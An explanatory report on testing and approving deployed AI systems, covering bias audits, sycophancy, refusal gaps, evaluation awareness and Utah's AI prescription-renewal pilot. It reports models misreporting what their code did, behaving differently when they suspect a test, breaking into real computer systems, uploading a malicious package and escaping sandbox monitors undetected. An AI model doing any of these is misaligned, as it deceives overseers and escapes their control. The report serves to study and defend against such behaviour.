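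Moving to a model that the provider ranks higher can also worsen results. Gemini 4 Neon, a mid-range model, had a better strict score than the flagship Gemini 4 Carbon. And the deployer may not choose the change. While Kelly and colleagues were preparing their benchmark, Google withdrew Gemini 3.5 Flash and sent requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A deployer still requesting the old model would have been using a model it had never tested.

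Any of the following should trigger a retest:

- the provider updates, replaces or withdraws the model;
- someone changes the standing instructions, the safety filters or a setting such as the amount of reasoning;
- the office connects a new tool, database or set of documents, or gives the system a new permission;
- the law, the office's rules or the kinds of people who apply change;
- caseworkers start correcting the tool noticeably more or less often;
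- a serious failure occurs, or researchers publish a new kind of attack that could affect the system;
- six months pass without a retest (an illustrative period), since the office may not know about every change.

The size of the retest can depend on the change. After correcting a typing error in the instructions, the office might rerun 300 stored cases overnight and compare the marks with the previous ones. After switching to a new model, it should repeat all four comparisons, including the attack test. The office should also replace some of the stored cases regularly, because staff who keep adjusting the instructions until the tool handles those 300 correctly may be improving it on those cases alone.

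None of this works if the office doesn't know that something has changed. Its contract should require the provider to give notice before changing or withdrawing a model, and to keep the old version available until the office has tested the new one. If the provider won't agree, the office can run a few dozen stored cases through the tool every morning before it sorts any real applications, and stop using it if the marks shift more than usual.

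## Testing ethical robustness

A system is ethically robust if its conduct stays fair and acceptable across different people, phrasings, pressures and settings, including when nothing suggests a test. A tool that marks the same application the same way every time can still treat some families unfairly. The housing office's tool would fail if it marked a family's application as routine because of a Somali surname, or withdrew a correct mark because a caseworker was annoyed.

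### Whose standard

A test of conduct needs a standard of acceptable conduct, and people disagree about who should set it. The provider has already set one by training the model to help with some requests and refuse others. It can test its standard on far more cases than a housing office could, but it answers to customers and investors, not to families waiting for a flat. Legislators have a better claim to speak for everyone, but a lot of bad treatment is legal. Applicants know best how a decision affects them, but they compete for the same flats and won't all agree on who should come first.

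A public office can start from the priority rules that its elected council approved. It can then ask applicants and caseworkers where those rules seem wrong, and have a named official settle any remaining disagreements. This procedure is workable but doesn't end the philosophical dispute, because a council can approve unfair rules and a majority can outvote the people those rules hurt. The office therefore also needs a few minimum standards that local opinion can't lower, some of which come from discrimination law. A private deployer has no electorate, so it has more reason to consult the people its system will affect.

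The written standard should be specific enough that two people who read the same output usually agree on whether it broke a rule. For each rule, the office records:

- the conduct it requires or forbids, in one sentence;
- which facts about a person may affect the output and which may not;
- a few borderline examples, with the decision on each;
- who approved the rule, and who objected and why.

Coscia and colleagues spent a year working with the learning engineers behind a digital textbook to turn broad ideas such as fairness and safety into five metrics made up of 20 measures. The measures sometimes conflicted, and the engineers still had to decide which mattered more in a particular response, though students might have weighed them differently.

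### Paired cases

In a paired test, the office makes two copies of an old application and changes only the details that indicate the applicant's group, such as the name. It submits the copies separately and compares the marks.

Pairs with matching marks don't show which group the tool favours, so the test uses only the pairs that differ. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which only the first group's copy is marked urgent, and *c* the number in which only the second group's copy is. McNemar's test compares them:

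χ² = (*b* − *c*)² ÷ (*b* + *c*)

In an invented example, 60 of 1,000 pairs favour one group and 30 favour the other. The statistic is (60 − 30)² ÷ (60 + 30) = 10. If the tool treated the groups alike, a result at least this large would occur only about twice in 1,000 tests (p ≈ 0.002), so chance is an unlikely explanation. Some of the 90 differences may be random, since an LLM can mark the same application differently on two runs. But random changes should favour each group about equally often.

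The p-value doesn't show how much harm the bias does. Here the gap is 3 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 1.2 to 4.9. If 2,000 applicants a year belong to the disfavoured group, roughly 60 of them lose an urgent mark because of the bias, though the number could be anywhere from 20 to 100. The office should decide beforehand on the largest gap it could defend, and pass the tool only if the whole interval is below that. Otherwise a badly biased tool could pass a test with 40 pairs because the sample is too small to detect the bias.

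An office that compares ten pairs of groups at the usual threshold of 0.05 has about a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, if the comparisons are independent. Dividing the threshold by ten lowers that chance to about 5 per cent, and a p-value of 0.002 is still below the new threshold of 0.005.

The result also depends on the choice of cases, because bias is more likely to appear in borderline applications. A model will probably mark a family sleeping in a car with a newborn as urgent under any name. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* pairs both clear-cut and ambiguous cases of anorexia. It also notes that a paired test can show that a demographic detail changed the output, but not why.

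### Bias in hiring and medical advice

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models with 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles written for real US job postings. The profiles in each pair differed only in the name, which was distinctively Black in one and distinctively White in the other. For each profile, the model answered yes or no to inviting the candidate to a phone interview.

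The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, returned a yes for only the White candidate in 953 pairs and for only the Black candidate in 443. This gap of 2.12 percentage points is slightly larger than the 1.6 points that an earlier field experiment found among human recruiters at large US companies. None of the 13 models released since 2024 significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, although two of those results are no longer significant after correction for the number of models tested. Most of the newer models also favoured women, one of them by 5.8 points.

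Gao and colleagues suggest that later training overcorrected for the earlier bias, but they didn't test this explanation. They consider bias in either direction unfair. An employer that wanted to offset past discrimination might disagree, and would have to state that aim in its written standard and check that the law allows it. An audit of last year's model is a poor guide to this year's, because even the direction of the bias can change.

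In a later audit, *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five current models. Each request asked for a rating, a yes or no, or a ranking of four candidates. After correction, none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference. The two audits conflict less than they seem to, because most of the gaps that Gao and colleagues found in recent models were about a point or less.

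To test whether their method could detect bias, Vohra and Ravikiran also planted biases of known size in the triage rankings. The method recovered the large ones well but couldn't reliably detect the smallest, so their result doesn't rule out small biases. A housing office can run the same check by altering some of the marks in its own results before the analyst sees them.

In the rankings, the candidate listed first gained about a tenth of a place, an effect at least comparable to any demographic one. This could become unfair if the office gave its tool each batch of applications in alphabetical order. Families whose surnames start with A would benefit every time, and surnames aren't spread evenly across ethnic groups. Shuffling each batch removes the problem.

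The evidence of bias is stronger in medicine. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* reports 136,000 responses from ten LLMs to cases written in 34 versions, each describing the patient differently. The models were more likely to recommend a mental health assessment for patients who were homeless (an odds ratio of 1.63 for Black homeless patients), on a low income (1.49) or unemployed (1.48). An odds ratio of 1.63 means that if the models recommended an assessment for 20 per cent of the comparison group, they would recommend one for about 29 per cent of Black homeless patients.

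*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a larger study by Omar and colleagues, in which nine LLMs gave more than 1.7 million answers about 1,000 emergency cases. Each case had 32 versions with the same clinical facts. The LLMs recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some groups of LGBTQIA+ patients as for other groups, and they recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients.

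Whether all of these differences are unfair depends on the standard. A doctor could argue that a patient being homeless is a good reason to ask about mental health, and a hospital might list homelessness among the facts that may affect advice. Ordering fewer scans for poorer patients with identical symptoms would be much harder to defend. Omar and colleagues found no clinical reasoning or guideline that justified the differences.

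A hospital has to test a model on the tasks it will use it for. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, which examines three Chinese models, reports that bias varied with both the task and the model. Qwen, for example, more often suggested a transfer for uninsured patients and rated women's need for pain medication lower.

### Pressure

A pressure test checks whether the system keeps to the standard when someone pushes it to do otherwise. Often the pressure comes from a user who wants the system to agree. LLMs are prone to sycophancy, or telling users what they seem to want to hear. *Unpredictable Safety* (Bugaud, 2026) cites earlier work that found sycophancy to be a side effect of training on human feedback.

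The housing office could take 100 applications that the tool marks correctly and have a tester, acting as a caseworker, object to each mark. The tester gives no reason, but repeats the objection several times, sounding more irritated each time, claims to be senior and mentions a deadline. The tester then takes 50 applications that the tool marks wrongly and, for each one, points out the fact the tool missed. The table shows invented results for three tools.

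| Tool | Correct marks dropped without a reason | Wrong marks corrected after a good reason |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 100 | 46 of 50 |
| B | 38 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| C | 1 of 100 | 9 of 50 |

Tool B changes a mark for anyone who objects, while tool C hardly ever changes one, even when the objection is justified. An office that tested only unjustified objections would have chosen C.

The other kind of pressure is towards a harmful shortcut, such as telling the tool to finish 300 applications by noon when there is time to read only 200. The tool can acceptably stop at 200 and report the rest as unread, but it should not mark them as routine. The tester should check the logs rather than the tool's own report. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes cases in which Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, misreported the numbers its code used in ways that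 concealed what the code did.

An ambitious goal can also create this pressure by itself. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The company blames motivated reasoning and the models' willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task, as well as poor operational security.

### Coverage

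A system may refuse one kind of harmful request but help with another. A coverage test looks for such gaps by sending comparable requests from many areas and comparing the refusal rates.

Bugaud tested five open-weight models with 12 to 70 billion parameters, using 20 scenarios in each of seven areas. Each scenario had two versions, a request to analyse a harm and a request to help commit it. The first column of figures shows the share of requests for help that the models substantially met. The second shows the share of cases in which a model recognised the harm when asked to analyse it but helped commit it when asked to help.

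| Area | Helped | Recognised the harm but helped |
|---|---|---|
| Human trafficking | 14.7% | 4% |
| Corruption | 21.7% | 13% |
| Environmental crime | 24.7% | 14% |
| Election manipulation | 25.0% | 14% |
| Labour abuses | 49.7% | 39% |
| Scientific fraud | 69.7% | 53% |
| Surveillance | 85.7% | 79% |

The rates at which the models helped with trafficking and with surveillance differed by 71 percentage points. The area of the request explained 36 per cent of the variation in the results, and the choice of model explained 15 per cent. Llama 3.3 never helped with environmental crime but helped with surveillance about half the time. Even the rate for a single area can mislead, because within labour abuses the models never helped to exploit migrants but met 84 per cent of requests to monitor workers.

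Bugaud chose the areas partly because they differ in how fully US criminal law covers them, so a random selection might have shown a smaller spread. LLMs also did all the grading, and no person checked it. Five commercial models, tested through a coding product with its own safeguards, refused far more often. The average share of requests they helped with ranged from 0.2 per cent (Claude Opus 4.7) to 12.6 per cent (GPT-4.1). Scientific fraud and surveillance again had the highest averages, but most of the individual rates were zero, so the results showed much less of a pattern.

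The models helped most where the US has no dedicated criminal law. Monitoring staff is legal in many workplaces, and plenty of managers would consider it normal. Part of the 71-point difference may therefore reflect disagreement about what counts as harmful. This is a reason to write a standard for harm before running the test.

For its own test, the housing office could list harmful requests that staff or applicants might plausibly make, such as inventing grounds to reject a family or finding the new address of someone's former partner. It should pair each one with a legitimate request that looks similar. A tool that refuses to summarise an application because it describes domestic violence fails a family that badly needs help, but a test with only harmful requests would count that refusal as caution.

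### Models that notice the test

All three procedures rely on a system behaving in the test as it would in ordinary use. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the term "evaluation awareness" for models recognising that they are being evaluated and changing their behaviour as a result.

Models now commonly recognise that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on that work, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no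 evaluation awareness to nearly the US level within months.

Models can find paired tests especially easy to recognise. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four identical applications under different names and later asked what the request was for, 89 per cent of the answers described a fairness or bias test. When the applications also differed in quality, only 2 per cent did. The figure for these disguised tests rose to 70 per cent when the question was multiple choice, but it was 74 per cent for sets with no contrast between groups, so the listed options probably suggested the answer. The housing office can make its test less obvious by submitting the two copies of an application days apart, among ordinary work.

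A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety tests with their behaviour in similar real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose or a wrong one shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions.

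In one task that tempted models to cheat, peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of taking the shortcut fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while its predecessor's barely changed, from 57 to 53. The fall may be because the line mentioned the test's purpose as well as its existence, so a model could work out what the testers hoped to see. The result comes from a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it tentative.

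Believing that a situation is only a test can also make a model more dangerous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. They were also running without the cyber safeguards of the released products. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious software package. Stan attributes the models' behaviour to the false information they had been given, but Anthropic found that they had also discounted evidence that the systems were real.

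Deployers can't rule out that a model suspects it is being tested just because it doesn't say so. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI systems for deception, warns that a model capable of deception could appear harmless in tests and act differently in use. It wants outside evaluators to have access to models' internal workings so that they can look for awareness that never appears in the written reasoning. AISI's results make this access more urgent. Without writing out its working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best model tested before it.

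### What a pass shows, and what real use adds

A pass shows that the system can meet the standard in the cases tried, and that it doesn't break the standard through ordinary bias or compliance that it has no reason to hide. This is useful because most of the faults described above appeared in tests that were barely disguised. A pass can't show how a model would behave if it recognised the test and was hiding something. AISI found that neither of two recent Claude models spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and couldn't rule out an effect of evaluation awareness.

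The office can reduce the doubt by running each test in an obvious and a disguised form. If the results match, recognizing the test probably makes little difference to how the model responds. If they differ, the disguised version is the better guide, regardless of which result is worse. The office can't inspect the model's internals, but it can ask the provider whether any outside evaluator has.

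Records of real use can reveal problems in cases that nobody staged. Suppose that caseworkers recheck 500 applications that the tool marked routine (all figures here are invented). Of the 100 in poor English, 9 (9 per cent) should have been marked urgent, compared with 12 (3 per cent) of the other 400. The gap doesn't prove that the language caused the errors, since families with little English may also have more complicated cases. The office can check the cause with a paired test, in which it rewrites the nine applications in fluent English with the same facts and runs them through the tool again.

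The same records show how often the tool drops a mark after a caseworker objects and which applications it declines to process. The office can't leave these checks to whoever reviews the marks, because professionals who see biased advice tend to be influenced by it.

Someone also has to search the records well. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents, which happened in January and was discovered only in August. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, using a simple filter to pick out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude reviewed. The wider search found no other case as serious.

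Automatic monitors also miss things, especially if they have access only to a system's actions and not its reasoning. According to 凤凰网, AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off, in simulated sandboxes, which are isolated environments meant to contain a model. In the weakest sandbox, the model escaped without triggering an alarm in 45 per cent of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16 per cent of all runs. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for misconduct that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. The housing office should have a person read a random sample of the records that its filters did not flag.

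## Combining the results, releasing in stages and withdrawing approval

The housing office's tests will probably produce mixed results. The tool might be lawful and well documented while the caseworkers who review its output miss most of its errors. Before it sees the results, the office should choose a rule for turning them into a decision.

### A minimum on every test, or an average

Suppose the tool scores 0.95 for transparency, 0.90 for legal compliance, 0.90 for technical robustness, 0.85 for ethical robustness and 0.30 for human oversight (invented figures, on a scale from 0 to 1). With equal weights, the average is 0.78, so the tool passes a threshold of 0.75 even though it would fail any sensible minimum for oversight.

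Letting a strong result on one test offset a weak result on another works well enough for choosing between two drafting assistants, but badly when the office relies on the missing property. Clear notices compensate a little for weak reviewers, because applicants who know about the tool can ask a person to look again, but most applicants won't ask.

The office could give oversight a larger weight. If the other four tests share the rest equally, the tool fails once oversight counts for more than a quarter of the total. But the next tool might be weak in legal compliance instead, and the office can't give each of the five tests more than a quarter of the total.

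Requiring a minimum score on every test also blocks some sound systems. If each of the five tests wrongly fails a sound system 5 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, 23 per cent of sound systems will fail at least one test (1 − 0.95⁵). Allowing a second attempt at each failed test sharply reduces this share, but it also gives bad systems another chance to pass. The table assumes that the relevant test catches a serious fault 90 per cent of the time and that every attempt uses fresh cases.

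| Attempts allowed on each test | Sound systems stopped | Systems with one serious fault stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 92% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 81% |
| 3 | 0.06% | 73% |

Allowing one retry may be justified if wrongly refusing a sound system would leave families waiting months for help. A third attempt adds almost nothing to a sound system's chance of passing. The office should fix the number of attempts in advance, because a project team that can keep retesting will eventually get a pass.

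The office can also combine the two rules by rejecting every tool that falls below a minimum and using an average to choose among the rest.

### When improving one property worsens another

Minimum scores are harder to meet when raising one score lowers another. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) gave an early demonstration of this, comparing small open models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF trains a model towards the answers that people prefer when they compare several. After this training, the models were better at recognising immoral conduct, but they also agreed with more stereotypes, gave less truthful answers and leaked more private information. Those models are now outdated, but the explanation is still plausible: people comparing two answers for helpfulness aren't checking them for privacy.

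Improvements in newer models can come with new problems. In Gao and colleagues' hiring audit, newer models no longer significantly favoured White names, but most of them favoured Black names. AISI's maths results showed that when a model can do more without writing out its working, there is less reasoning to monitor.

A deployer creates similar conflicts when it adjusts a system. The housing office could set its tool to pass more doubtful applications to caseworkers, but the caseworkers have only 500 hours a year for reviews. The figures below are invented.

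| Applications passed to caseworkers | Wrong marks among the rest | Time for each review |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 150 | 30 minutes |
| 2,500 | 60 | 12 minutes |
| 4,000 | 30 | 7.5 minutes |

If the office can defend at most 80 wrong marks and a careful review takes ten minutes, only the middle setting is acceptable. If no setting met both conditions, the office would have to hire reviewers, narrow its use of the model or stop using it. After fixing a failure on one test, the office should rerun all the tests, because the fix may have lowered another score.

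### Arguing the case in writing

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. It starts with a main claim, divides that into smaller claims, and lists the evidence and assumptions behind each. Britain has long required safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms.

The housing office's main claim might be that the tool will leave no more than 40 urgent families a year marked as routine. One smaller claim could be that a fixed rule sends every application mentioning a newborn to a caseworker. The evidence would be a test of that rule on 300 applications, and the assumption would be that applicants mention their newborns.

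A safety case can deal with weaknesses that a scoring rule handles crudely. An average lets good documentation offset bad oversight without anyone explaining how. A strict minimum may reject the tool even if the fixed rule protects the families reviewers would have missed. With a safety case, the office has to describe that protection and defend it to a critic.

But the person writing a safety case usually wants the system approved, and a long document can make a weak argument look thorough. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft, which killed 14 people, found that its safety case had become a paperwork exercise. Those who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. The housing office should pay someone outside the project to look for facts that would defeat the argument. It can keep minimums for any property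 essential to the argument and use the safety case to decide what else is acceptable.

### Utah's prescription pilot

In January 2026 an AI system from the company Doctronic began handling requests to renew prescriptions in Utah. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The system checks for a newer prescription through Surescripts, a network that supplies records of dispensed medicines. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and whether the drug still works. It either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the request to a doctor. It can't start a new drug or change a dose.

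The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. For 12 months, the state gave Doctronic this relief:

- Its AI may authorise a pharmacist to renew a Utah resident's verified prescription.
- The state's licensing division won't take action against it for doing work that normally requires a licence.
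- The division won't discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on renewals that relied on the AI, if the doctor has no direct contact with the patient or other providers.
- The AI is exempt from some telehealth rules, including the duty to give patients their medical records.

Privacy law still applies, and injured patients can still sue. Federal law also still applies, because Utah could waive only its own rules. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that neither state nor federal law technically allows AI programs to handle prescriptions. The federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, but that could change.

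The list of about 190 permitted drugs includes birth control and treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It leaves out controlled substances, injectables and short courses of antibiotics. The state says it also leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. This is doubtful, because doctors commonly use blood tests to manage two drugs on the list, metformin for diabetes and levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid.

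### Which 250?

The agreement sets out three phases:

| Phase | Cases | Doctors' review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives it |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | A monthly sample of 5 to 10 per cent, plus a quarterly analysis of cases passed to doctors |

Accounts of the first threshold differ. In MedBound Times' *Utah Becomes First State to Launch AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, while the signed text plainly counts 250 patients in total. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the state has since changed the rule. Each group of medications now advances separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the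 move. (The office describes the old threshold as 250 prescriptions in total, which doesn't match the signed text either.)

The new rule is stricter. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes. If each class is a group, doctors will review at least 2,250 prescriptions before every group has left phase one. But common drugs will make up most of each group's count. The cardiovascular group could advance after 240 renewals for ordinary blood pressure pills and ten for all its other drugs combined.

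Even 250 renewals without a serious error would show only that the serious error rate is probably below 1.2 per cent. The agreement lists benchmarks for each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark. The state does set pass marks for its newer pilots, in which AI diagnoses a few simple conditions and recommends treatment. Before moving to later review, those systems must agree with doctors at least 95 per cent of the time over hundreds of cases and must not have missed any condition that should have stopped them.

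### What the agreement rates measure

Doctronic's application cited a company study in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 per cent of 500 urgent-care video consultations. Their leading diagnoses matched in only 81 per cent. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the results persuaded the founders that their system could renew prescriptions safely, and also impressed the state's Department of Commerce. The study was relevant, but it did not cover renewals, which involve different questions from treating a new complaint such as a sore throat.

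The state's figures for the first five months do concern renewals. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and passed the other 28 per cent to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. They considered 31 per cent of the cases passed to them overly cautious. Out of every 100 requests, that comes to roughly the following:

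| AI's decision | Requests | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend renewal | 72 | 66 | 6 |
| Pass to a doctor | 28 | 19 | 9 |
| Total | 100 | 85 | 15 |

The figure to compare for safety is 91 per cent, because a mistaken renewal can hurt someone, while an overcautious referral mainly takes extra time. Agreement over all decisions was about 85 per cent.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives a third figure, 97 per cent, for the share of recommended renewals that at least one of two doctors found appropriate. The second doctor reviewed cases in which the first had asked for more information, so the second review could only raise the figure. A fair comparison would also have the second doctor review a random sample of the renewals the first had approved.

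The reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about dizziness, the doctor might not have known the patient was dizzy. According to slides from the State of Utah, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That suggests some of the 9 per cent reflects ordinary differences between doctors, but two doctors who agree can both overlook the same missing question. Planting errors in the reviewers' ordinary work would show how often they notice such errors.

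### The licensing board objects

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter that strongly recommended suspending the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the pilot only after its launch. Its members argued that each renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust doses and check for side effects and interactions. They warned that patients who keep refilling without this may stay on outdated treatment for years.

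The state refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Officials replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. They also noted that the board was supposed to agree on such letters in public meetings. They offered to review the data with the board, whose role is advisory, and the two sides later set up a joint working group.

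The state's reply is fairly persuasive for phase one, provided the doctors review carefully, but weaker for phase three, when most patients could get a renewal without any clinician seeing their answers. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Stanford Law School's summary of a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, adds that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for other checks. The agreement does limit how many renewals a patient can have before seeing a clinician, in person or by video, and how much care patients lose will depend on that limit.

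### Access to medical records

Surescripts can show that a patient collected a drug, but not the blood test that might have led a doctor to stop it. In a memo of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) compared three options. The state could require Doctronic to obtain the patient's medical record or hold a free video appointment before renewing a prescription. It could instead require Doctronic to recommend these steps and record why a patient declined, or it could leave the pilot unchanged.

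The office recommended the softer requirement. It pointed out that Utah pharmacists can already give emergency refills based on dispensing records, that clinicians often approve refill requests after a limited review of the patient's history, and that about 22 per cent of adults in the state have no primary care provider. A strict rule could exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help.

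These comparisons are fair up to a point. But an emergency refill is a stopgap, and the pharmacist may know the patient. The memo itself concedes that records matter most in managing chronic disease, which is what Doctronic's patients need. It argues that the drug list already leaves out the medicines for which records would matter most, yet a few pages later it proposes extra laboratory checks for drugs still on the list:

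- **Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel**, which prevent blood clots: questions about bleeding before each refill, a first supply of only 30 days, a doctor's visit at about day 90, reviews twice a year, and current laboratory results on file.
- **Chlorthalidone**, a diuretic: a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a doctor's visit at day 90.
- **Prednisone**, a steroid, when taken long-term: a doctor's visit at day 60 and every three months afterwards.

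These conditions are sensible, and they undercut the argument for a soft requirement. A better rule would vary by drug and make records compulsory wherever a recent test result could change the decision. The memo also called for removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug. The state has since removed it and butalbital, a headache medicine.

The memo found another problem in Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped most claims at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for claims about renewals. Even without these terms, it is unclear who would pay for a mistake. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said the courts had not yet worked out whether the company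 behind an AI has the same responsibility as a doctor. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance that covers its AI.

### Security findings and the latest position

About three months after the pilot launched, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported that neither Doctronic nor the public had notified the office of a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the risk in cases where its AI and doctors disagreed as ranging from none to "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who attacked the system had found potential vulnerabilities. The office judged that the pilot's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevented the system from issuing controlled drugs.

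That answer works better for accidents than for attacks, because attackers aren't typical users. Still, someone who fooled the system could obtain only drugs on the list. In phase one they would also have to get past a doctor, so the risk grows once the doctor is no longer involved.

The office also reported that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet. Doctronic's co-founder cites 125,000 deaths a year in the US from people not taking their medicines. That is a reason to try the pilot, but it doesn't show how many of those people would take their medicines if renewals were easier.

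Seven months in, the pilot was still in phase one, according to Fierce Healthcare, and the state had started an independent review of the data. The original term ran to October 2026, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says the pilot will continue only if the office decides to extend it. The office's public list of authorised pilots gives the term of each.

Meanwhile, Utah had approved three more pilots by October, which could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). In December, Constantin described Legion Health's plan to have AI renew some psychiatric prescriptions for stable patients (2026, *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah*).

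### The pilot on each test

The state didn't design the pilot around the tests in this table, but its documents contain enough to apply them.

| Test | In the pilot's favour | Needed before most renewals go unreviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of information | 91% agreement on recommended renewals | Independent review of approved renewals; data on what happened to patients |
| Transparency | Patients must acknowledge a notice about the AI; pharmacists can see which renewals it produced; it logs every decision | Evidence that patients understand the notice; numerical pass marks |
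| Human oversight | A doctor approves every renewal | A measured catch rate, with some reviewers from outside the company |
| Legal compliance | Written relief from state rules; patients can still sue | A firmer answer on federal law and on liability |
| Technical robustness | Identity checks, hard stops, referral of complex cases | Proof that Doctronic has fixed the vulnerabilities, from a new team of attackers |
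| Ethical robustness | Anecdotal reports that support in several languages helps | Error and referral rates by language, income and ethnic group |

On this evidence, phase one is defensible. The drugs are mostly familiar, each patient already has a prescription, and a doctor can stop a bad renewal. Its main weakness is that nobody outside the company can yet tell how well the doctors catch errors. The evidence doesn't support phase three for any group of drugs. Averaging the results would hide this, because the pilot's notices and logs are good.

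The state has a partial answer, since it never claimed that the system was ready for phase three and the phases exist to collect the missing evidence. A staged release suits that purpose because some faults appear only in real use, but it works only if the end of each stage depends on the results. The US federal exemption for small, short pilots also leaves open what happens when a pilot ends. Besides an end date and a maximum number of people, a deployer should write down the evidence needed to leave each stage, who decides, and what would return the system to an earlier stage.

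### What should trigger withdrawal

The state or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, but officials who have publicly backed a project may hesitate to do so. Automatic rules leave less room for hesitation. In the newer pilots for diagnosis and treatment, companies must report any severe harm, critical failure or data breach within 24 hours, and doctors then go back to reviewing every case. Doctronic's agreement requires reports of harm but has no automatic return to full review.

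A deployer could set triggers at different levels:

| Response | Triggers |
|---|---|
| Stop at once | The system renews an excluded drug or one for the wrong person; it may have contributed to a serious injury; an attack succeeds in real use; the logs stop recording |
| Return to review of every case | The provider changes the model or its instructions; doctors disagree more often than a set limit; error rates differ too much between groups of patients |
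| End the approval | The legal basis lapses; the provider withholds information; the same fault returns after a repair; the trial ends without a measurable benefit |

The table should include model changes because, according to TechTarget, Mello warns that once a system is adopted, vendors may change it significantly without the same degree of scrutiny.

The limit on disagreement needs a number. Suppose doctors review a random 200 recommended renewals a month and normally disagree with 9 per cent, as in Utah's first five months. That is about 18 disagreements a month. At that rate, doctors would reach a limit of 30 disagreements by chance in about one month in 250. If the true rate doubled to 18 per cent, they would reach it in nearly nine months out of ten. A limit of 20 would catch smaller changes, but it would cause so many false alarms that staff would soon ignore it.

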